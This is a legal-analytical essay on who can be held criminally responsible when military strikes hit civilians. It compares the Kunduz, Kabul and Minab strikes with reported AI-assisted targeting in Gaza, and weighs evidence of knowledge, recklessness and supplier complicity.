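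The case against a supplier is much stronger when the supplier knew of the unlawful use. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, the gas the SS used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. Because the firm also sold the gas for killing pests, the prosecution had to prove that the men knew about the murders. A former bookkeeper testified to having read a travel report in which the owner, Bruno Tesch, recorded a proposal to gas people. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy to death. It acquitted the firm's technician after hearing that there was little evidence he could influence the sales.

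A Dutch court made a similar distinction in 2005. It convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical used to make mustard gas, but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because it could not establish that he knew of a genocidal intent. In both cases, the buyers deliberately used the substance to kill people unlawfully. The supplier of a targeting system that makes unintended errors is in a very different position.

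A supplier who knows of crimes may still escape conviction at the International Criminal Court for aiding them. Under customary law, as Coco describes it, a person aids a crime by deliberately giving help that has a substantial effect, knowing that it assists the crime. But Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute requires the person to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A company director who keeps supplying updates while reading reports of deliberate attacks on clinics knows of the crimes but can plausibly say that the purpose was to get paid. Evidence of purpose might come from work that only makes sense as help with a crime, such as removing protected medical sites from the system's exclusion list after the customer has explained why it wants them removed.

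Article 25(3)(d) is usually the better charge, because the prosecutor can prove knowledge of the group's intention instead of purpose. Coco gives the example of a technology supplier who maintains a client's AI system knowing that the client intends to use it for crimes. The prosecutor must still identify a group with a common criminal purpose. An air force that bombs a clinic by mistake is not such a group, even if the supplier expected mistakes. The Court can try only individuals, so any case would be against a director or an engineer rather than the company.

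### Why blame settles on the most junior person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. The operator instead protects the system and the people behind it by absorbing the blame. One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators misread the situation, and much of the blame fell on them.

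Gaeta describes the conviction of a Tesla driver whose car ran a red light on Autopilot near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. Autopilot apparently made no difference to the driver's responsibility, because Tesla sold it as driver assistance and drivers had to stay alert. That may have been fair to this driver, but Tesla's description of the product also helped determine who was held responsible. The supplier of a targeting system can similarly describe its product as a tool that only makes recommendations.

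The high mental standard for war crimes gives the analyst some protection against those charges, but not against national offences based on negligence. The log also contains far more evidence about the analyst than about the colonel. Scharf and Bazzy warn that punishing only the analysts would leave a faulty procedure in place. According to the reports they cite, the analysts who did the 20-second reviews in Gaza mainly checked that the person was male, and a protocol allowed them to accept the system's lists with little scrutiny.

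Command responsibility can make knowledge harder to prove. To convict a general, the prosecutor has to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, so the case may begin with the prosecution of an analyst. The general also has a duty to refer suspected crimes to the authorities, and can show diligence by handing the analyst over. An analyst who expects this has a strong reason to say nothing, even though the analyst may be the best witness to what a colonel ordered and what the general heard.

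Prosecutors can reduce the problem by investigating how the minimum score was set and how the warning was designed before deciding whom to charge. They might also offer the analyst immunity in exchange for testimony. This would be a good choice if the analyst had merely worked at the pace the colonel set, but a poor one if the analyst had recognised the clinic.

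## What investigations found before 2026, from Kunduz to Gaza

In three well-documented strikes in Afghanistan, people chose the wrong target without any reported help from AI. Each time, investigators concluded that those responsible had honestly believed the target was legitimate, and nobody stood trial. These cases provide a useful baseline for comparison with Gaza, where Israeli officers have described a much larger bombing campaign that relied on decision-support systems.

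### The tankers at Kunduz, 2009

On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base, and villagers came to help free them or collect fuel. The base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein, feared that the Taliban would use the tankers as bombs. At 1:49 the next morning, two American jets bombed the tankers on his orders.

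Nobody knows exactly how many people died. German prosecutors estimated about 50 dead and injured, most of them Taliban. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians, while UN human rights staff counted 74 dead civilians, many of them children. Germany paid the families of 91 people who died.

Germany's federal prosecutor, the Generalbundesanwalt, opened a criminal investigation in March 2010 and closed it five weeks later. The Generalbundesanwalt's *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010) explains why. The prosecutors had 164 folders of government files and about half an hour of video from the jets, and they questioned all four soldiers who had been in the command post, including Klein.

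Klein said he had been sure that only Taliban were at the tankers. The prosecutors believed him, and they had more than his word to go on:

- An informant repeatedly reported that no civilians were present, and the rest of his description matched the video.
- Klein had his staff call the informant at least seven times before the attack.
- It was the middle of the night during Ramadan, in a Taliban stronghold, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away.
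- Klein rejected larger bombs and forbade the pilots to attack people who fled.
- About four hours earlier, he had refused to bomb an abandoned German truck because there was a building 65 metres away.

The refusal to bomb the truck is probably the best of this evidence, because Klein refused before he had any reason to defend himself. The seven calls are more ambiguous. Someone who keeps asking whether civilians are present may suspect that they are. The prosecutors thought Klein was only checking whether anything had changed, which is plausible, since people were moving around the sandbank all night. But every call went to the same informant, and asking him seven times was little better than asking once if he was lying or couldn't tell villagers from fighters.

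The captain who dealt with the informant considered him usually reliable, the highest rating he had given any Afghan source, but told Klein that nobody could be completely certain. Klein's position was much like that of an analyst who knows that a targeting system sometimes makes mistakes but sees nothing wrong with the recommendation in front of them.

German law on excessive civilian harm required Klein to have been certain that such harm would occur, and the prosecutors found that he had expected none. They also considered murder under ordinary German law. The elements of murder were present because Klein had meant to kill people, but the prosecutors decided that the attack was justified because it complied with international humanitarian law. They added that even if he should have foreseen several dozen civilian deaths, these would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage.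 On that view, proving that Klein had been careless about who was on the sandbank would not have been enough to convict him.

A parliamentary commission was more critical, concluding in 2011 that Klein had broken some of the NATO force's rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, although he had acted to the best of his knowledge. He had declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy, when they were not, to get the jets. He had also rejected the pilots' suggestion of flying low over the sandbank to scatter the crowd. The prosecutors considered any breach of internal rules irrelevant to whether the attack was lawful. The Defence Ministry closed its own disciplinary inquiry without finding any dereliction of duty, as The Local reported.

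Abdul Hanan, whose sons aged 12 and 8 died in the strike, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the investigation had been inadequate. In 2021 the judges unanimously disagreed. Extracts from the judgment, compiled by Rešlová in *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, show that they criticised Klein's involvement in some of the first interviews and visits. But they thought this had not spoiled the investigation, because radio recordings and infrared video that nobody could have tampered with supported the finding about his state of mind. ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), a response from a Berlin human rights group, called the outcome disappointing but welcomed the ruling that Germany had a duty to investigate.

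The judgment strongly supports preserving records immediately after a strike. But the recordings the judges mentioned cover only part of what Klein relied on. They show the view from the jets and what his staff told the pilots. The informant's assurance that there were no civilians reached Klein by word of mouth, through an interpreter and the captain. As evidence of that assurance, the prosecutors relied on the soldiers' testimony and their notes from the time. If it had come from a decision-support system with a good audit log, the investigators could have read the exact message Klein received.

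### The hospital at Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). American investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured, and MSF later raised the death toll to 42.

The American command in Afghanistan appointed three generals from outside the country to investigate. According to CENTCOM (2016), the US military command for the region, they interviewed more than 65 people, including hospital staff and the aircrew, and collected over 3,000 pages of evidence, much of it classified.

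Investigators found that the crew that attacked the MSF hospital in Kunduz had been looking for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away, and that the hospital roughly matched that building's description. MSF had given American officials the correct coordinates, and the military had put them on its no-strike list. But CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that the crew did not have ready access to the list during the attack.

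The investigators concluded that neither the crew nor the soldiers on the ground knew they were attacking a hospital. The American commander in Afghanistan accepted that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but did not consider this a war crime. CENTCOM explained that the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Commanders took administrative action against more than a dozen people, such as reprimands, removal from command and retraining, but nobody faced criminal charges, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016).

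When the first findings came out in November 2015, MSF said they showed "gross negligence". In its response to the full report, it objected that intent does not determine whether an attack was a grave breach. MSF was right that the crew need not have meant to hit a hospital, since the Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, but the tribunal did not accept negligence.

CENTCOM's published summary establishes that nobody knew the building was a hospital, but doesn't discuss whether anyone realised it might be the wrong building and kept firing. A prosecutor applying the tribunal's test would need to know that, and would have to look for the answer in the crew's conversations.

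People's knowledge also changed during the attack. The gunship opened fire at about 2:08. From about 2:19, MSF staff told American officials that the hospital was under attack, but the officer on the ground did not halt the strike until about 2:38. The investigators called the response during those 19 minutes inadequate. At first it was unclear who was firing, and the messages had to pass through several levels of command, so some Americans knew the hospital was under attack while the crew still did not. A prosecutor would have to establish who knew what at each minute and whether they could have stopped the gunship.

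Afterwards, the military began loading the no-strike list into aircraft systems before take-off. That should make the same mistake less likely, and would make it harder for a later crew to claim they had no way of checking.

### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport. American personnel had followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and thought he was preparing another bombing.

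The Pentagon at first defended the strike but admitted its mistake in September. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then interviewed 29 people. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns," according to Axios's *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He found no violation of law and no criminal negligence, the article reported.

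Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Once the team suspected Ahmadi, they interpreted his ordinary errands as steps in a plot, and they did not need a computer to recommend his car to make that mistake. This bias is as useful to the defence as automation bias.

According to the NZ Herald, Said told reporters that the planners "had a genuine belief" in an imminent threat and that their mistake was not negligence. Sincere belief is a good defense against a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, but it doesn't settle whether the planners were negligent. Video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, which Said thought was easy to miss at the time. He may have been right, but outsiders could not check his reasoning because his report was classified. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike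 Report* pointed out that the public received a single page.

In 2023 the New York Times obtained part of an earlier military inquiry through a lawsuit. It showed that analysts saw signs of civilian deaths within minutes of the explosion and assessed within about three hours that at least three children were dead. This gives a court almost no evidence of what anyone knew before the launch, but it raises doubts about the military's early public statements.

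In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone over the Kabul drone strike. Its spokesman said there was "not a strong enough case" for holding individuals accountable, according to the Inquirer's *No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike* (2021). OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reported that the founder of the charity that employed Ahmadi called the decision shocking.

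### What Israeli officers said about Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Israeli targeting systems comes from +972 Magazine, an online publication run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Their reporter Yuval Abraham published two long investigations, in November 2023 and April 2024. The systems have different functions:

- The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets.
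- Lavender rates people from 1 to 100 according to how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
- "Where's Daddy?" tracks people already chosen as targets and alerts officers when they enter their family homes.

According to the April 2024 investigation, engineers trained Lavender on information about known militants, and it searched the rest of Gaza's population for people with similar characteristics. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target. Early in the war, the list reached about 37,000 names. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these systems described them to Abraham on condition of anonymity. The Guardian published their accounts the same day the investigation appeared, but Abraham had supplied them, so its article was not independent confirmation.

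| Figure | What it reportedly refers to | Evidence other than anonymous officers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day | Output of the Gospel in the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before | Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, gave these figures on the record |
| 37,000 people | The number Lavender marked as suspected militants at its peak | None made public |
| 10% | Lavender's error rate in a manual check of several hundred names | None made public |
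| 20 seconds | The time one officer spent on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man | None made public |
| 15 to 20 civilians | Deaths permitted in a strike on a junior militant | The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike |
| More than 100 civilians | Deaths permitted in some strikes on senior commanders | The New York Times also reported a few such approvals |

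The New York Times said it had reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. Because of its reporting, the casualty limits are much better supported than the 10% and 20-second figures.

The 10% figure appears to measure errors in Lavender's recommendations before the brief human check. Checking that a target was a man would have removed few of those errors, since most of the civilians wrongly listed were probably men too. The sample reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, and not everyone in Hamas is a fighter. The share of listed people whom the army could not lawfully target may therefore have been higher than 10%.

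The officers also said that the army approved widespread use of Lavender after seeing the result of this check. If so, a prosecutor would want the document that recorded the result and the names of those who read it, because these would show what risk they knowingly accepted. There was no comparable evidence of the reliability of Klein's informant, only a captain's opinion.

If an officer used "Where's Daddy?" to wait until a man was at home with his family, a prosecutor would have less trouble proving that the officer foresaw civilian deaths. The argument would turn to whether those deaths were clearly excessive and whether the officer thought so. The officers also described long delays between an alert and an attack. Sometimes the target left during the delay, and the bomb killed his family but missed him. An officer who knew that this kept happening and didn't check again before attacking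 would have difficulty calling the next such strike an honest mistake.

The officer who spoke of 20 seconds said he had "zero added value as a human". That admission would be powerful evidence in court, but he made it in an anonymous interview with a journalist, not in a witness statement. The published accounts mostly describe general practice without connecting it to particular strikes. A prosecutor would have to find the officer, persuade him to testify or obtain the records, and show which targets he had approved.

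### The Israeli military's reply

In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Responding to the New York Times, it acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October 2023 but said its forces had followed the law.

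The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with an earlier public talk. In 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, told a conference at Tel Aviv University how his team had used known members of a militant group to find others. He also said that people still made the decisions. The talk supports the officers' account of what the software did, but it doesn't support their claim that people did little to check it.

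Another possibility is that the written rules required a full examination and the officers routinely skipped it. A prosecutor would then have a clear case of neglected duty, but not yet of a war crime. If commanders had authorised the 20-second reviews, the officers could say they were following procedure, and investigators should question the commanders instead.

### What official bodies have done

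No prosecutor is known to have charged anyone over a target that an AI system helped to choose, in Gaza or elsewhere.

In Israel, a military fact-finding body examines suspected violations and passes its findings to the Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The body is not known to have published any findings on Lavender or the Gospel. Its best-known case, which involved no reported use of AI, concerned the April 2024 drone strikes that killed seven World Central Kitchen workers. Within days, the military published its findings that officers had wrongly believed gunmen were in the charity's vehicles and that commanders had broken procedure. It dismissed two officers and reprimanded others. The outcome closely resembled that of Kunduz in 2015, where the military also found an honest but careless mistake and imposed administrative punishment.

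Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, reviewed 52 cases from October 2023 to June 2025 in which the Israeli military had said it was investigating or would investigate alleged wrongdoing. It found only one that had led to a prison sentence, for abusing detainees. In 46 cases, the military had either found no fault or reported no outcome. The charity relied on English-language reports, so it may have missed some results.

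Israel's Supreme Court set a higher standard in 2006, when it ruled on a petition that the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel and another human rights group had brought against targeted killings. The court required a thorough and independent investigation after an attack on a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities, and the investigation had to cover how accurately the army had identified the target. Applying that requirement to Lavender would mean examining an enormous number of approvals. Whether the requirement covers most of them is disputed, because Israel would argue that members of Hamas's armed wing are not civilians.

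UN bodies have gone further, but with little direct evidence about the software. In November 2024, a UN committee on Israeli practices in the occupied territories criticised AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. The committee relied partly on media reports, so it added little to the evidence +972 had already published.

The UN's commission of inquiry on the occupied Palestinian territory and Israel concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding Israel rejects. The commission inferred intent from officials' statements and the pattern of Israeli conduct across the war. Investigators can use that method without knowing what Lavender displayed to an analyst, but they cannot use it to determine whether a given analyst knew that a particular man was a civilian.

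In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant, but it has not publicly addressed AI. Most of the allegations concern starvation and the denial of aid. The judges also found reasonable grounds to believe that both men were responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians, but said the prosecution's material supported such findings for only two incidents, which they did not publicly identify. That is a low number after more than a year of bombing, and it shows how much harder it is to prove that an attack was aimed at civilians than that it killed them.

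The judges applied the law of wars between states to the two men, so prosecutors could bring the charge of clearly excessive harm over Israeli strikes in Gaza. The reported limits of 20 or 100 civilian deaths are relevant to that charge, because an order permitting such losses is evidence of what commanders expected. Because a limit is not an estimate, prosecutors would still need to know how many deaths the officers expected from a particular strike and what advantage they hoped to gain.

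### What Microsoft could see

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, mostly in data centres in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. When planning to attack someone in a crowded area, officers could look through the calls of people nearby.

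In May 2025 Microsoft announced that its first investigation of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza. But it admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, so the investigation could not rule out harm from that use.

After the August report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith said the reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's own records and never opened the customer's files. He also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not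 access because of its privacy commitments.

| Microsoft could see | Microsoft could not see, or did not look at |
|---|---|
| How much storage the ministry used, and where | The recordings themselves |
| Which AI services it paid for | What officers searched for |
| Contracts, accounts and staff messages | Whether a search led to a strike |
| What its own engineers had discussed with the customer | Anything on the military's own servers |

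Microsoft's records could help show what its managers knew about the customer's plans, especially if engineers had discussed the phone recordings in messages. They could not show what an Israeli officer believed about a target. Even as evidence of Microsoft's knowledge, they would have little value unless a prosecutor could connect the storage of those recordings to a crime. The reviewers were checking compliance with the company's terms of service, which ban mass surveillance of civilians, and a breach of those terms would fall far short of proving that anyone knowingly assisted a war crime.

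A Microsoft manager who had received a general assurance in May could plausibly claim to have known nothing about the recordings. That claim would be much harder to make for a manager who supplied similar services to the same unit after the September announcement.

The review also came too late to preserve everything. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. That put it beyond the reach of Dutch authorities, who might otherwise have obtained it for the International Criminal Court. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about Microsoft's handling of Israeli military data. The regulator can demand a company's records, but it would decide only whether the data processing was lawful, not whether a strike was a crime.

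### Which obstacles are new

In all three Afghan cases, an honest mistake was a complete defence to the most serious charges. The armed forces also controlled most of the evidence and kept much of what they found secret. These obstacles would have hindered prosecutions over Gaza even if officers had drawn up every target list by hand, without AI.

| Problem for a prosecutor | Afghan strikes | Gaza, as the officers describe it |
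|---|---|---|
| The belief came from an unreliable source | An informant, a rough description of a building, and misread video | A score based on similarities to known militants |
| Someone can explain the source's mistake | In principle, because investigators can question an informant or a witness | Only partly, because no person chose the reasons for the score |
| Those involved remember the decision | Usually, because they spent much of a night or a day on it | Often not, because one officer approved dozens of targets a day |
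| Knowledge is spread among many people | Yes, especially during the attack on the hospital | Yes, and now also among those who chose the minimum score, and suppliers |
| Somebody had measured the risk of error | No | Reportedly yes, at about 10% |

The biggest change between Kunduz and Gaza is the number of decisions. The prosecutors who investigated Klein could read 164 folders about one strike and question everyone who had been in the room. No prosecution office could do that for 37,000 names. Investigators would have to choose a few strikes, and they would need the army's records to choose well. Alternatively, they could look for policies that applied to all the strikes, such as the minimum score or the limit on civilian deaths. This would direct attention towards senior officers, but proof of a reckless policy doesn't show which strikes killed people whom the army had mistaken for fighters.

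Klein had to persuade prosecutors that he trusted an informant whom he had reason to question. An Israeli officer's trust in a Lavender score would be easier to believe, because he could say that the army had tested Lavender, approved it and told him to use it. That defence would make things worse for whoever approved Lavender, if they knew about the 10% error rate and dropped the checks anyway.

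No outside investigator is known to have seen Lavender's records, so it isn't known whether they are better or worse than the notes and video from Kunduz. If the system overwrote each score when new data came in, even an Israeli prosecutor with full access might not be able to tell why a man was on the list on the night his house was bombed.

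## The Minab school strike and the finding of recklessness

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly in attacking the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Unlike the Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender, which described its general use, this case concerns a single attack, and anyone can check the building's history in satellite images. The mission had strong evidence about the school but much less about the people who chose it as a target or how far they relied on the Maven Smart System.

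### The morning of 28 February

The missiles hit on the first day of the American and Israeli war, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the building, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's March analysis. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the mission counted two hits on the school a short time apart, the second on the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. Just Security counts three hits and says the principal took pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them before the second missile hit that room.

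Both accounts identify the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. Munitions experts examined images of fragments, and the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk diving into the neighbouring naval base. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) points out that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war.

The mission ruled out a stray missile, finding that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". Kumar describes satellite images showing at least seven impact sites in the base next door, some in the middle of buildings and one on the roof of a medical clinic. Kumar infers that the attackers deliberately struck most of the buildings in the compound, which fits the theory that they thought the school was part of the base. A clinic is normally protected too, so they may also have worked through a list of buildings without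 checking what each one was for.

Counts of the dead differ, though the exact number does not affect what anyone intended or knew. According to Shalev, Minab's prosecutor reported 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). In March, Just Security reported at least 165 deaths, and in April, Kumar reported at least 175. The two lowest totals are easier to check because they include a separate count of children.

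### A school with a military label

The school building once belonged to the base, which the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards uses. Kumar reports that satellite images reviewed by Human Rights Watch show a wall going up between the school and the base from February to September 2016. The site also lost its watchtowers and gained three entrances for the public, a playground with sports markings on the asphalt, and blue and pink paint on its walls. The school's website showed photographs of girls in uniform. The Asser Institute found nothing to suggest that the building was in military use at the time of the strike.

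The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies American commanders with intelligence on foreign forces, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM) created the target coordinates from the agency's outdated data, according to a New York Times report quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026). The newspaper relied on unnamed officials and others familiar with the preliminary findings of a military inquiry.

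American doctrine should have prevented this. According to Just Security, the rules require current target data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so officers may not simply accept an inherited label. A military lawyer also reviews the targets, but would have found nothing wrong with a file based on the old label. Just Security therefore describes the failure as systemic rather than individual. That explanation is plausible, but every possible defendant would also have an interest in a court accepting it.

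Later reporting made the error look more avoidable. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report that cited officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. They said that at least some American intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but that the information never reached the main targeting database. Even if this is true, it remains unclear whether anyone who planned the strike knew about the changes.

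### What Maven is reported to have done

In March, officials mostly blamed people. Just Security reported that investigators were considering human error, an AI-assisted mapping tool or a combination of the two, but that officials thought AI was an unlikely cause. Semafor also reported that humans, not AI, were to blame.

By September the emphasis had shifted, and the officials in Bloomberg's report described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Outlook India reported the same month that Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

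These accounts may all be true. The original error was an old database entry that people failed to correct, and any program that reads such an entry will repeat it. Just Security suggested in March that Maven or a similar tool might have "laundered" the old label, making an existing error look like the result of careful analysis. In that case the software could have worked as designed, and officers might not have looked at a newer picture because they relied heavily on the software.

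A prosecutor would need to know what Maven did with the label, because different answers would affect the case in different ways:

- If officers had already chosen every building in the base and used Maven only to plan the strikes, their false belief came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. AI would have little to do with anyone's state of mind.
- If Maven recommended the school and officers accepted the recommendation, they could plead reliance on the system, much as the analyst in the example strike would.
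- If Maven warned that the data were old or offered a newer image, its log could be the best evidence of recklessness in the whole case.

The Pentagon has not said publicly which of these is closest to what happened. Even "heavy reliance" is ambiguous, because it helps a junior officer who trusted the screen but could hurt a commander who knew the data were old and that staff had stopped checking them.

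At the time of the strike, Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If a supplier's managers don't know this, they can tell a court very little about what the officers saw.

Most of what the public has learned about the decision comes from people who have not given their names.

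| Claim | Basis | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Tomahawk hit the school | Video, fragments and weapons specialists | Yes |
| A wall separated the school from the base by September 2016 | Satellite images | Yes |
| The attackers aimed at the school building | The position of the impacts and the UN mission's analysis | Largely |
| Officers used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency | Unnamed officials | No, though the school's history makes it likely |
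| Some analysts had noticed the changes | Unnamed officials | No |
| Staff relied heavily on AI | Unnamed officials | No |
| Palantir's software was not at fault | The company's own statement | No |

### How the UN mission reached recklessness

The UN Human Rights Council created the fact-finding mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. Its three members, chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, published the report that covers Minab, A/HRC/63/61, on 17 September 2026. Their investigators used satellite images, videos, photographs and munitions analysis. They also interviewed 73 people for the report as a whole, much of which concerns Iran's killing and torture of its own citizens.

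The mission found that an American missile hit the school in Minab and that the school was its intended target. The building was "clearly identifiable" as a school, as quoted in *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026). To explain why the attackers had failed to recognise it, the mission cited credible civil society organisations, which agreed that the most likely explanation was failures in verifying the target, including reliance on outdated intelligence (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The mission judged the failure to be "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness".

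Under that conclusion, the strike was probably a mistake. The attackers meant to hit the building, but the mission did not find that they meant to hit a school. The mission had made a more serious finding against Israel in an earlier report. It found that Israel had "intentionally" directed a June 2025 attack at a civilian object, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026).

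For Minab, the mission chose the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". Neither the Rome Statute nor Protocol I lists this crime in that form, although the Red Cross study of customary law does. The term is unusual for a precise strike on one chosen building, unless the mission was using the broader definition, which covers failing to verify what the target is.

The inference from a failed check to recklessness is the weakest part of the reasoning. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The playground and the painted walls show that a check would have revealed the school, and it is hard to believe that anyone who studied a recent image failed to notice it. But officers reportedly struck the school because they relied on old data. If they never looked at a recent image, the playground and walls show only how easily they could have found out, which is evidence of negligence,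 perhaps gross negligence.

The mission's conclusion can be defended on other grounds. Professional targeters know that buildings change hands. The Minab site was fixed and the United States chose the day the war began, so the strike could have waited for a newer photograph. An officer who knew that the photograph was about ten years old, understood what might have changed and approved the strike without any urgent reason consciously took an unjustified risk. That officer would be reckless even without having seen the playground. A prosecutor would still have to identify such an officer and prove what the officer knew about the age of the data.

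Kumar's argument has a similar difficulty. Kumar says that any reasonable commander would regularly update satellite images, and asks whether attackers who didn't do so recklessly disregarded a substantial risk. But comparing the attackers with a reasonable commander is a test for negligence, not recklessness. Kumar's questions about the no-strike list are more useful to a prosecutor. If the school was on the list, somebody may have ignored it, and if Minab had no list, somebody may have decided to attack the town without one.

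Other lawyers had been more cautious. In March, Amnesty International (2026) called the strike a reckless indiscriminate attack only on certain conditions. Kumar quotes an April joint statement by more than 100 US-based international law experts, who thought the strike probably violated humanitarian law but could be a war crime "if evidence is found that those responsible were reckless". The September reports about the analysts may be a step towards such evidence, if somebody involved in the strike had read what the analysts wrote.

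Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The criticism is fair and carries some weight because Rona has argued elsewhere that the strike could be a war crime under American law. A fuller account would have explained why the failure at Minab shows awareness of a risk when similar failures do not. For example, a UN commission on Syria examined an American strike on a mosque that killed 38 people. In the passage Kumar quotes, the commission found that American forces had failed to take all feasible precautions and had violated humanitarian law, but it did not mention recklessness. The Minab mission may have had good reason to go further, since the school had been separate from the base for almost ten years.

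### What the mission could not obtain

Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Iran did not allow the mission unhindered access to the country and answered only about a quarter of its requests for information. The investigators therefore had to infer the attackers' state of mind from the target, the damage and other people's explanations of the error.

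They could reach a finding on that basis because they needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" it, the standard the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran also used in its 2025 report. A "most likely explanation" can meet that standard, but it would not be enough at a criminal trial, because on the public evidence an honest mistake, or even a grossly negligent one, remains a reasonable possibility.

Geoffrey Corn's warning against inferring a crime from the damage applies only partly here, because the mission also established where the missiles were aimed and how visible the school was. But those facts concern the target, and a conviction depends on the state of mind of the people who selected it.

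### From "the United States" to a person

The mission found that "the US" had acted wilfully. States don't have minds, so a finding like this must either depend on what particular officials knew or combine what many of them knew. Combining their knowledge does little harm when the aim is to hold the state responsible, but a criminal court can't do it.

Knowledge about the Minab site may well have been divided among different people. If the anonymous officials are right, some analysts knew that the site had changed, but the Central Command officers who chose the target may never have heard about it from them or anyone else. The United States as a whole had the information and attacked anyway, but on those facts alone, neither the analysts, who did not choose the target, nor the officers committed a war crime.

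In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) ask whether the available evidence shows a violation of humanitarian law. They leave American accountability to a second article, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. This division suits the evidence. The public record already supports a strong argument that the United States broke the rules on precautions, because officers had feasible ways to discover that the building was a school, but it doesn't yet identify anyone who suspected the building was civilian.

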